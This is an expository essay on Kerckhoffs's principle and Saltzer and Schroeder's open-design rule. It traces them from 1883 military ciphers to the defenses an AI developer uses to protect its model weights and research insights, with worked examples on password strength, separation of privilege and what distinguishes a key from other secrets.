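# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Open Design in Organizational Security

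## Kerckhoffs's rule for military ciphers

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cryptographic system should remain secure even when an adversary knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, set it out in 1883 for the ciphers of the French army. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended it to computer protection as the rule of open design. Companies also protect their secrets by controlling who may open which files, arranging their networks, vetting their staff and watching for intruders. Should these defenses also remain secure when an adversary knows their design?

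### System and key

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into one that only the intended recipient can read. French officer cadets learned a simple one around 1880 at the military school of Saint-Cyr. The sender and the recipient agree on a short word, say BAC. The sender writes it repeatedly beneath the message, then moves each letter of the message forward in the alphabet by the number of places set by the letter beneath it (none for A, one for B, two for C). To encrypt the order *Détruisez le tunnel* ("Destroy the tunnel"), the sender starts by moving D one place to E, leaving E unchanged, and moving T two places to V. The whole order becomes EEVSUKTEBMEVVNPFL, and the recipient, who knows the word, moves every letter back.

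The word BAC is the key. The system is everything else: the rule for shifting letters, the sliding paper strips the cadets used to apply it, and the practice of choosing a key of three to five letters. According to the cadets' textbook, an enemy who captured the strips would learn nothing from them without the key. Kerckhoffs reproduced this lesson in *La cryptographie militaire* and added in a footnote that if officers really used keys that short, a codebreaker would need barely half an hour to read their messages, even without the strips or the key.

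Kerckhoffs explained how to break a cipher with a repeating key in the February instalment of *La cryptographie militaire*. When the same letters of a message fall on the same letters of the key, the same group appears twice in the enciphered text, and the distance between the two is a multiple of the key's length. In a 36-letter example, he found repeated groups 6, 15, 21 and 21 letters apart. The largest number that divides all of these is 3, so the key has three letters. The codebreaker then sorts the text into three columns, assumes that the most common letter in each stands for E, the most frequent letter in French, and works out the shifts. Kerckhoffs's example deciphered to *Personne ne peut déchiffrer votre dépêche*, "No one can decipher your dispatch".

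An enemy who gains nothing by learning how a cipher works may still be able to break it. Keeping all the secrecy in the key does not strengthen a weak cipher, so Kerckhoffs made strength a separate requirement.

### The article of 1883

*La cryptographie militaire* appeared in a French military journal in January and February 1883. *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* (Guillot, 2013) identifies the telegraph and the defeat of 1870 as its background. Since the Renaissance, messengers had carried enciphered dispatches between correspondents who looked up words in codebooks. The telegraph allowed many more people at many levels of an army to exchange messages, so armies now had to protect a whole system of communication rather than single messages. Kerckhoffs made a similar distinction, writing that many ingenious devices would serve for a temporary exchange of letters between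 a few individuals, but that army commanders needed a method that would last indefinitely because they could not replace it whenever they wished.

At the time, the French army mostly limited ciphers to its commanders in chief. Reformers such as General Lewal wanted every regiment, column and post to have one. Kerckhoffs agreed, but he thought the available ciphers were poor. He reported that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it. The son deciphered the dispatch within a few hours.

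A cipher fit for an army, he wrote, had to meet six requirements:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. The system must not require secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into the enemy's hands.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they please.
4. The system must work over the telegraph.
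5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long series of rules.

Nobody disputed Kerckhoffs's requirements that a cipher suit telegraphy, be portable and be easy to use, but his other requirements met resistance. Some experts held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need resist only that long, and that officers could always change the key. Kerckhoffs thought this plausible but wrong. A besieged commander's report to the relieving army stays sensitive for much longer than a day, and an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one under the same key. He wrote that the freedom to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during the upheavals of a long campaign.

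The requirement that a cipher system need no secrecy now bears Kerckhoffs's name. By secrecy he meant that of the system's physical parts, such as tables, dictionaries and machines, and not that of the key. His main argument was that if these parts must stay secret, only a few people can hold them, which would again limit ciphers to commanders in chief. If the army issues them widely, it may lose them in any engagement in which a holder takes part. Kerckhoffs stressed that one could accept this argument without suspecting subordinates of dishonesty, though he also knew of theft. In Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

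Kerckhoffs mainly criticized the code dictionary, a book the army then used to replace words and phrases with numbers. He granted that the best dictionaries protected messages better than any other known method, as long as the enemy had no copy. But an enemy could buy a printed book, and guarding it caused trouble even when nobody stole it. In January 1871 the Prussian general Werder could not immediately read a telegram from his king's headquarters because the dictionary was in a case on a distant wagon. In September 1877 an Ottoman official went away for some days and took the dictionary with him by mistake, so his commander in chief could not read a pile of dispatches.

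Kerckhoffs made an exception for embassies. A secret dictionary was practical and safe there because civilized countries treated diplomats, their papers and their baggage as inviolable, and embassies had trained clerks with time to check their work. He was judging a secret system by who holds it and how easily an enemy can reach them. The exception matters when the rule is applied outside the army, since a company may also keep an arrangement within one building and a small trained staff. But a company has no diplomatic immunity, and its staff go home every evening and sometimes leave for competitors.

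Much of Kerckhoffs's list of requirements concerns people and procedure. An officer should memorize the key because he could lose a written copy. One person should be able to operate the cipher, and it should have few rules, because officers use it in the field and under pressure. Kerckhoffs also wanted officers to study codebreaking so that they would stop making the mistakes that reveal the key of even a good cipher. Guillot also reads the article as a study of how the telegraph affected the organization of the army's cipher services.

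Gantmann and Akhawe argue in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that digital systems have made Kerckhoffs's requirements for telegraphy, portability and ease of use largely irrelevant, and that readers too often forget the clause about replacing the key. The first point is fair for ciphers, since software now does the work that an officer did with paper strips. It is less clearly true of defenses that people still carry out themselves, such as checking a visitor or approving a request for access, where a long series of rules is as much of a burden as it was in 1883.

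### Shannon's restatement

Kerckhoffs also expected the objection that no system could be wholly secure if the enemy might know it. He agreed that a mathematically unbreakable system was impossible under his conditions, but wrote that one that was unbreakable in practice would do. The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that Kerckhoffs had conceded too much, since a system can be mathematically unbreakable even if the enemy knows it.

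Shannon began with exact definitions. Write *M* for the message and *E* for the enciphered text. Enciphering is then a transformation

*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*,

where the index *i* stands for the key. The system is the whole family of transformations *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, together with the probability that the sender chooses each of them. The key picks out one member of the family. The Saint-Cyr cipher with three-letter keys is a family of 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 transformations, and BAC selects one. A family with a single member would give no secrecy at all, because the codebreaker would know as much as the recipient. What protects the message, on this account, is the existence of all the other keys that the sender might have chosen.

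To make the problem tractable, Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning every possible encryption transformation and its probability, but not which one was chosen. He proved that perfect secrecy is still possible, so that an enemy who intercepts the ciphertext learns nothing about which message it hides. This requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

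Shannon assumed that codebreakers know which system they face, but admitted that they often do not. His theory can account for this by treating the unknown system as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type becomes an extra part of the key. This adds little protection, because three equally likely types multiply the possibilities by three, while one more letter in a Saint-Cyr key multiplies them by 26.

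That reply works only if the enemy can list the candidates, and a wholly new system might not be on the list. Even for such a system, Shannon thought it "pessimistic and hence safe" to assume that the enemy knows it, and realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. He did not say how long that takes. The delay hardly matters for a cipher, since a designer can easily assume the worst, but it may provide most of a secret's value in other defenses.

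### Two readings of the principle

Cryptographers shortened Shannon's assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim. The maxim is only the first of two claims that people who cite Kerckhoffs often treat as one. The **design assumption** is that one should build as if the adversary knew the system, whether or not anyone publishes it. The stronger **publication rule** is that one should show the system to outsiders.

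The standard definition of Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a design to be published. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that security must lie in the choice of keys and that everything else "should be considered public knowledge". A designer can consider a design public and still keep it in a safe. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in the RISKS Digest (2009), an online forum on computer hazards, that Kerckhoffs told people to make the system secure even if the enemy has a copy. He did not read Kerckhoffs as telling them to publish everything or to keep everything secret. Bellovin recalled that a former official of the US National Security Agency told him the agency's computer security center assumed that the Kremlin would receive serial number 1 of any new device.

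Once the design meets that test, Bellovin saw nothing wrong with also keeping it secret, as one more obstacle for the enemy. His example was Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its keyboard was connected to a set of rotors by fixed wiring that was not part of the key. British codebreakers lost time because they did not know the wiring, though it would have been a mistake for Germany to rely on that secret.

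The case for publishing a design is that outsiders who examine it find weaknesses its inventors missed. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued this in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, and quoted Kerckhoffs's no-secrecy requirement in support. Bellovin's two positions are easier to reconcile than they may seem. The 2002 draft concerned algorithms and products that many people use and many can help to repair, and even for these he and Bush accepted that a manufacturer should learn of a flaw before the public does.

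Kerckhoffs leaned further towards openness than Bellovin's summary suggests. He wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a cipher that military schools could teach openly, pupils could describe to anyone, and neighboring countries could copy. But he argued for this because secrecy kept ciphers out of most officers' hands and ignorant officers made blunders, not because strangers would find the flaws. At the end of the article he praised a new enciphering machine that he said needed no secrecy, but he declined to describe it on grounds of propriety, because a military commission was still considering it.

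Shannon's theory has a similar history. It goes back to a 1945 report that was classified "confidential", as the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) recounts. In that report, Shannon first told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Keeping the report secret did not contradict this advice if the advice is understood as a design assumption.

Both readings rule out security through obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of the system, rather than of keys, as the main protection. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, uses the phrase for software vendors' habit of leaving security holes unfixed and undocumented and trusting that nobody would find them. According to the entry, this never works for long. CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, published a milder view that obscurity works in many cases and is not bad in itself, but that vendors should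 not depend on it as their primary protection. An organization therefore has to work out which of its secrets only add to its defense and which ones the defense depends on.

### What an AI developer protects

Developers of advanced AI are a hard case for the principle because states want what they have and much of their protection consists of arrangements and people. Their most compact asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the data, research and computing that went into it. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, described the weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Their report covers 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the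 report.

The other asset is algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learned the techniques could skip years of work. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in conversation. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain them. The experts consulted for it rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

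The defenses they describe come in five levels, each designed for a more capable attacker than the last. The lower two are ordinary good practice. At the third, a developer classifies its data, segments its network, checks its suppliers and runs a program against insiders, people with legitimate access such as employees and contractors. At the top two, it vets staff to government standards, restricts researchers' travel and communication, and works in isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals. From the second level up, the defenses are organized around compartments, which keep particular information within a group of people and systems so that fewer people know the whole.

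In Kerckhoffs's 1883 terms, the weights and the insights are the message. The system consists of everything around them, namely the access controls, which decide who or what may use a resource, the network layout, the rules for hiring and compartments, and the monitoring. An organization could publish any of this without publishing the weights. Insights are harder to separate from the system, because the researchers who know them also understand much of the protection from using it daily.

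## Saltzer and Schroeder's open-design rule for computers

Computers of the 1960s and 1970s were so expensive that many people shared each one. A time-sharing machine switched rapidly among its users' programs, so that each user seemed to have a slower computer of their own. Everyone's files sat on the same disks, so the machine had to stop users from reading or changing one another's work. Multics, on which Saltzer and Schroeder both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early system whose builders put serious effort into this protection. Security teacher and writer Richard Smith (2012) recounts in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that Saltzer published an overview of Multics's protection in 1974, which included five design principles he saw in the system. A year later, he and Schroeder expanded the overview into a tutorial with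 eight principles.

The first example in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is an airline. A reservation agent may make bookings, and cancel them for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline might want to deny these lists to reservation agents, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. The computer must then restrain an employee who has a valid account. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

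They also warned that security is a negative requirement. To prove that a system prevents all unauthorized use, one must show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. In exercises on many general-purpose systems, testers had always found a way in, and nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight principles drawn from experience:

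- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object.
- **Open design:** do not keep the design secret or depend on attackers' ignorance of it.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only the access that the job needs.
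- **Least common mechanism:** minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly by habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one of them, its builders should check carefully that they have dealt with any resulting problem or that it is unimportant. On this view, a company that keeps part of its security design secret has not necessarily made a mistake, but it should know what would happen if the secret got out.

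The principles also cover only mechanisms inside the computer. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that an owner might meet some protection needs by external means such as "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences". Anyone who applies open design to a company's guards, vetting and office procedures therefore extends the rule to matters they set aside, and has to check whether the reasons for it still hold there.

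### Three reasons for open design

Under the open-design rule, protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a whole design. If a program compares what a user types with a stored password, an attacker who reads the program learns only that a password is necessary. If the program instead admits anyone who types an undocumented command, the attacker can find the command and use it to get in.

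The password must still be hard to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for the rule. If protection rests on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Skeptical users can also check that the system is adequate before relying on it. Finally, it is unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret.

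Saltzer and Schroeder (1974) added the argument from wide distribution late. The draft of the tutorial they had circulated for comments the previous October contained only the arguments about reviewers and skeptical users. They also added a footnote to the published version acknowledging that some people, especially those used to military security, did not accept open design. These critics generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted to keep the design secret because secrecy might make breaking in significantly harder and, above all, increase the risk of detection.

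The critics in the footnote accepted the design assumption but rejected the publication rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording combines the two. It begins with "the design should not be secret" and then turns to what the mechanism should depend on. Security specialist Adam Shostack notes that people still loudly contest the opening statement in *Friday Star Wars*, a series of posts that illustrates the 1975 principles with scenes from the films. His example is the Death Star, a space station that rebels destroy after studying stolen plans. Shostack argues that the Empire's engineers should have expected a leak, because they could not easily change the station afterwards, and that they might then have spent half an hour looking for the flaw while there was time to fix it. He does not think the Empire should have published the plans.

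### Baran's precedent

Saltzer and Schroeder did not credit the rule to Kerckhoffs, who does not appear in their hundred references. They did cite Shannon, but only in a later passage on encryption research. For open design they cited a 1964 memorandum by Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND who was designing a communications network for the US Air Force that could survive a heavy attack. They may have chosen Baran because, as they explain in a footnote, they tried to credit the person who first noticed that an idea from another field applied to protecting computers.

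In *On Distributed Communications*, the ninth of eleven volumes on the network, Baran (1964) questioned the assumption that anyone with a security clearance must be trusted and that anyone without one is a potential spy. He fully expected spies to be inside the protected structure already, and tried to design the network so that the information they could steal would be too expensive to be worth having. *Baran on Net Security* (1996), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the memorandum's table of contents, which includes a chapter called "The Paradox of the Secrecy About Secrecy". According to Smith's *Security Design Principles*, Baran argued that the designs of secure systems, even ciphers, should be unclassified.

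Baran expected spies, which strengthens the case for an unclassified design. If some of the people cleared to read a design are enemy spies, classifying it mainly keeps it from honest outsiders. This argument does not depend on how many copies of the system exist, so it applies to a single company's system as well as to a product on sale.

Baran followed his own advice and left the volume on secrecy unclassified. But in the final volume of the series, he listed among the network's disadvantages that no specialist in secrecy had yet examined its cryptographic features, and that his own analysis rested on the open literature and "a little common sense".

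Other readers did find faults. Noel Chiappa (2011), in *Paul Baran*, a post to a mailing list on internet history, reported that two further volumes were classified. One covered cryptography, and the other, on "Weak spots and Patches", described a couple of bugs that readers of the eleven open volumes had found, along with the fixes. Readers could therefore study the design while the list of its known faults stayed secret. A company can do the same by showing its security design to reviewers but restricting their findings until it has repaired the faults.

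### The three reasons inside one organization

Unlike the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, a company's internal defenses are not sold, and the company has only one set, so the argument from wide distribution mostly does not apply. It still applies in part because much of any company's defense consists of commercial products, such as login software and badge readers, which an attacker can buy and take apart. The company's own arrangements also become known to a fairly large number of people, because employees and contractors learn the parts they work with and remember them when they leave. A recovery procedure that only three administrators know may stay secret for years, but the procedure every researcher uses to request access to a file probably will not.

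How long a secret lasts depends on who holds it, as with Kerckhoffs's embassies. A company can estimate how long each part of its defenses will stay secret, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder could assume that the design of a widely used operating system would become known.

The argument about reviewers still holds even if the public never sees the design. The company only needs to be able to show it to people without endangering what it protects. If a defense relies on attackers not knowing the design, every auditor, hired tester and new security engineer who studies it could defeat it or give it away. The company then has a reason to limit the number of reviewers, which may leave flaws unfound. If the defense relies on keys instead, the company can show the design to fifty reviewers without giving any of them a key, though they may still not find enough flaws to justify the effort.

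A full review of an organization, however, may reveal more than a mechanism, such as which employees can approve a transfer of the model weights. An attacker can bribe or deceive those employees, which is impossible with a password. Saltzer and Schroeder's assurance that a review need not compromise the safeguards is therefore less reliable when some of the safeguards are people.

The skeptical user has a less obvious counterpart in organizational security. In 1975 this was someone about to store their own information on a shared computer. A company's defenses have no outside users in that sense, but outsiders still suffer if the defenses fail. An AI developer's customers entrust it with their data. Governments may fear that a rival state will steal its models, and the public may be harmed by what the thief does with them. All three have reason to ask whether the protection is adequate.

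Customers, members of the public and governments differ in what they can do if they are not satisfied. In their principle of least common mechanism, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted dissatisfied users to be able to substitute their own function or do without it. A customer can similarly take its data elsewhere. A member of the public cannot opt out of the consequences of a theft, and so has a stronger claim to reassurance than a time-sharing user had, but usually less power to get it. A government can require an inspection by law or as a condition of a contract.

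This part of the rule does not require general publication either. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a skeptical user "may be allowed to convince himself", and a company can arrange this by letting in an inspector who must keep the details confidential. That could satisfy a government or a large customer, but the public would have to rely on the inspector's honesty and competence, or on any summary the company published.

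Inspecting a design also proves little unless the company follows it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed certifying that hardware and software "are actually implemented as intended" as a separate security technique. An inspector can compare the running software with the version that reviewers approved. If the design requires two managers to approve every transfer of the weights, the document proves only that the rule exists. The inspector also needs to see the approval records or test whether a transfer with only one approval goes through.

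### Least privilege and separation of privilege

An attacker who knows the design can tell whom to target. Least privilege and separation of privilege make this risk acceptable by reducing what the attacker gains from any one person. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Separation of privilege divides control between two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information.

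Smith illustrates separation of privilege with the safe that held the launch codes for Titan II nuclear missiles. The safe had two padlocks, and the two members of the launch crew had to open it together. Anyone can understand the arrangement from Smith's photograph, but that knowledge is not enough to open either padlock.

A made-up calculation shows how much the two principles can contribute. Suppose that any one of five engineers can authorize a copy of a developer's model weights. An attacker knows all their names and has a 2% chance of corrupting each of them, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting at least one is

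1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If every copy requires two of the five, the attacker must corrupt at least two people, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

If the work needs only two authorized engineers, the other three would lose their authorization under least privilege. The attacker would then have to corrupt both remaining engineers, which has a 0.02² = 0.04% chance of happening. The calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the rule and the names, so leaking either would not raise these probabilities.

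The assumption that the two approvals are independent matters more than the exact percentages. A forged order from the chief executive might deceive both engineers, and two close friends might agree to steal the weights together. Two approvals also give much less protection if the second person routinely signs whatever the first signs.

Least privilege also gives a company a reason not to publish everything. Most employees do not need a list of the engineers who can release the weights, so a need-to-know rule would keep it from them. Taken literally, the statement that a design should not be secret would let anyone read the list. The two principles do not conflict if open design means only assuming that attackers know the design. The company can then limit the list to people who have a reason to see it, including reviewers.

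### The rule's later history

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, included most of the eight principles. In 2012, Smith judged that five of them still thrived: open design, least privilege, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. He based this on textbooks, teaching standards and common practice, and did not measure how often designers follow the principles.

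Smith's main evidence for open design was the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted through an open process with published tests and analyses. The National Security Agency resisted open cipher designs for decades but now uses this one for classified information. This is strong evidence for open design in ciphers, but much weaker evidence for it in the internal defenses of a single organization.

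Smith included open design in his textbook as the advice to build "a security mechanism whose design doesn't need to be secret". He presented this as repeating the 1975 principle, but it keeps only its assumption about design.

In Smith's view, three principles had faded by 2012: economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted small mechanisms because inspectors had to read them line by line, but Smith saw no real market for simplicity, since companies attract buyers by adding features. Modern networks also spread access decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make the whole decision. The loss of simplicity affects open design too, because a reviewer with permission to see everything may still struggle to understand how the parts work together.

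Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek kept open design as a principle in their 2009 textbook and added another, "minimize secrets". Smith explains that secrets should be few, changeable and hard to guess, because each one adds to the work of running a system. He recalls a fighter jet project from the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed cryptographic keys, which he calls a management nightmare. A company that tries to keep every detail of its defenses secret takes on a similar burden, which may lead its staff to guard the important secrets less carefully.

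While textbooks taught the rule of open design, security specialists spread a cruder slogan against obscurity. Eugene Spafford accepts some of the blame in his CERIAS essay *Security Through Obscurity*. He helped popularize the phrase, though he did not coin it, in talks in 1990 and in *Practical Unix Security*, a 1991 book he wrote with Simson Garfinkel. He traces the idea to Kerckhoffs and explains it using the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's term "brittle". A defense that depends on a secret algorithm is brittle because it gives little or no protection once an attacker discovers the algorithm. If the attacker hides the discovery, the owner may keep trusting the defense for a long time.

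Spafford objects to people later using the slogan as if secrecy never contributed anything. A secret design makes attackers do more work and may force them to probe the system, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. The critics in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 footnote claimed the same two advantages for secrecy. The detection advantage has probably grown since then, because it depends on someone keeping watch. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that computers rarely relied on records of intrusions, which a clever attacker could erase, whereas Smith found that logging had become an essential part of every secure system.

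Spafford recommends building several layers of protection, so that a system can tolerate the disclosure of a flaw until its owners repair it. He thinks owners are wrong to try to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely. But he also describes passwords as a form of obscurity, since they too protect a system only while attackers do not know them. Saltzer and Schroeder instead count passwords among the keys that a system should depend on in place of attackers' ignorance. Applying their rule therefore requires a way to tell keys from other secrets.

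## What makes one secret a key and another part of the system

Specialists have written little about what distinguishes a key from other secrets. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) found that there are few detailed sources on obscurity and that the field's consensus against it is based more on experience than on written argument. Much of the useful reasoning is in blog posts and magazine columns.

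The computer scientist Edward Felten wrote one of these posts, *Security by Obscurity*, for the CITP Blog at Princeton University. He argued that Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to be careful about which secrets to rely on, not to avoid secrecy altogether, which would almost never be feasible. Keys make better secrets than algorithms for two reasons. First, people can easily use different keys in different times and places, so losing one does limited harm, whereas varying an algorithm is hard. Second, if a computer picks a key at random, the key's owner can calculate how much work an attacker needs to guess it, but nobody can calculate how hard it is to guess which algorithm someone uses. In a 2008 comment on Spafford's essay *Security Through Obscurity*, Felten added that people who can quantify a risk can also decide whether it is acceptable in the system as a whole.

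Shostack reads Kerckhoffs as saying that security must not rely on the secrecy of anything that is hard to change. A castle's commander can easily change the times and routes of patrols, but not the location of the walls or the source of the water. Those fixed facts leak over time, and the commander can do little about it even after learning of the leak. This reading merges two separate requirements in the 1883 article, that the system not need secrecy and that correspondents be able to change the key when they please, but it is still a good practical test. Diffie (2003), in *Decrypting the secret to strong security*, gave the same advice: "A secret that cannot be readily changed should be regarded as a vulnerability." The owner of a leaked cryptographic key can change it, but an operating system that depended on secrecy stays vulnerable after a leak until someone pays for a new design.

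A key must be hard to guess as well as easy to change. A company can rename a server in a minute, but if the new name follows the same pattern as the old one, an attacker may guess it almost as quickly.

### Five properties

A key is a secret that is hard to guess, cheap to replace and separate from the mechanism that uses it. To apply this definition to an organization, it helps to split it into five properties:

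1. Attackers cannot feasibly guess the secret.
2. The owner can replace it cheaply.
3. The owner can revoke it for one holder without disturbing the others.
4. Losing it does only local damage.
5. Ordinary use does not reveal it.

Felten's reasons concern guessing and local damage, and Shostack's concerns replacement. Revocation matters because organizations give secrets to many people, some of whom leave. The requirement about ordinary use keeps a key separate from its mechanism.

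### The arithmetic of guessing

Cryptographers measure how hard a secret is to guess in bits. If a secret has *N* equally likely values, it holds

*b* = log₂ *N*

bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of values. Shannon likewise defined the size of a key as the logarithm of the number of possible keys. An attacker who tries the values one by one finds the right one about halfway through on average. At *r* tries a second, this takes about *N*/2*r* seconds.

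Suppose that a company names its servers, or the web addresses of its AI models, by a scheme that leaves 1,000 likely values. The name holds about 10 bits. At one try a second, an attacker needs 500 seconds on average, or a little over eight minutes. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even at a trillion tries a second, finding it takes on average

2¹²⁸ / (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds,

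which is more than 5 × 10¹⁸ years. An attacker whose computers become a thousand times faster gains about 10 bits. That is all the protection the server name had, but the key would still last for more than 10¹⁵ years.

How long a password withstands guessing depends on where the attacker can test guesses. A random password of twelve lower-case letters and digits holds about 62 bits. Guessing it through a login page that allows ten tries a second would take billions of years. An attacker who has broken in and copied the file that the computer checks passwords against can test guesses on other machines, and at a trillion a second would need about 27 days.

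The formula assumes that all values are equally likely, which is rarely true of secrets that people invent. If half of a company's employees choose the company's name followed by the year, an attacker who tries that password first can open half the accounts, no matter how many other passwords were possible.

It also assumes that a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If attackers could check each bit of a 128-bit key separately, they would need at most 128 tries. In 2003, the cryptographer Matt Blaze publicized a weakness of this kind in buildings where each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, a person with one ordinary key, access to its lock, a few blank keys and a metal file could make the master key. The method works out the master key one cut at a time. If a key has six cuts, each with ten possible depths, there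 are a million possible keys, but testing the cuts separately takes at most 6 × 9 = 54 tries. Blaze later wrote that burglars and college students had long passed such methods around as folklore, while the people who relied on the locks did not seem to know about them.

### When a secret gets out

If 2,000 employees each spend five minutes resetting a password, a company can replace all of their passwords with about 167 hours of work. That is little enough work to do as a precaution, which helps against thefts that nobody has noticed. Rebuilding a headquarters every year in case someone has copied the plans would take far too much work. Replacement has limits even for keys, since a thief who used an old password to copy a developer's model weights still has the weights after the reset.

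A secret is easier to revoke when only one person holds it. Suppose forty people share the code to a door and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody leaks it that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%, and the company must then give everyone a new code. It must do the same whenever one of the forty leaves. Giving each person a different code does not make a leak less likely, but the company can cancel the leaked code alone and check the door's records to see whose it was. The cryptographer Bernstein (2013) wrote on his microblog that large, structured secrets with many users, which he called obscurity, tend to leak much more quickly than random secrets with one user, which he called keys.

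Shostack once described the essence of Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that an attacker who learns one key learns nothing that helps to break messages under another. He later called this "a great mis-statement" of Kerckhoffs, but it is a good definition of local damage. Matthew Priestley applied the idea to passwords in *Obscurity as Security*, a 1999 essay for the technology site Slashdot, writing that cracking a password does damage only within that password's scope. That scope may be wide, since an administrator's password may open every file in the company. If an employee uses the same password at work and on a shopping site, a breach of either could expose the other. In a building with a master key, every ordinary lock contains information about the key that opens them all.

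The last property explains why a mechanism makes a poor secret. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asked why people can hide a key but not a program, when a computer stores both as strings of bits. He answered that encrypted data only has to stay secret, whereas a disguised program must also run like the original. Anyone who has the program can study what it does, and theorists have proved that some programs cannot perform their function without disclosing their code. An organization's rules also have to be used, and using them reveals them. An employee who requests access to a file learns who approves the request, how long approval takes and which reasons the approver accepts.

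Calling something a key does not give it these properties. Pavlovic describes how film companies encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, but each disc had to contain its own key so that players could show the film. So the protection depended on viewers not knowing where to find the key. The cipher was also so weak that a computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying every possibility.

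### A password, a floor plan and an employee's memory

| Property | Password | Floor plan | Employee's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess | Yes, if long and random | Only in its details | Varies from fact to fact |
| Cheap to replace | Yes | No | No |
| Revocable for one holder | Yes, if nobody shares it | No | No |
| Local damage | Yes, unless reused or very powerful | No, it covers the whole building | Depends on the job |
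| Not revealed by ordinary use | Mostly | No, people walk through the building | No, work involves talking |

A password can have all five properties, but the company has to require random passwords, forbid people to share them and limit what each one opens. A password is most vulnerable in ordinary use, because employees type the whole secret into login pages, including forged ones.

In a well-known but disputed case, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in May 2013 that hackers had stolen the plans of a new headquarters for ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. The plans included the floor plan and the layout of the cables for the security and communications systems, according to Parry's *China steals new Australia spy agency blueprints, report says* (2013). iTnews' *Chinese hackers steal ASIO blueprints, Defence docs* reported that the agency had to either gut and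 redesign the $630 million building or continue in a state of heightened caution. Technology Decisions' *ASIO blueprints stolen by Chinese hackers* (2013) reported that security officials denied the theft. A newspaper report cited in Nextgov's *Australia* (2013) said that the theft had happened at least three years earlier and no longer put operations at risk.

Whichever account is right, any owner whose building's floor plan is stolen faces the choice that iTnews described. Nobody can reset a building, so the owner must either pay to rebuild much of it or protect it as if the enemy had the plan. The second option amounts to adopting the design assumption after the walls and cables are already in place.

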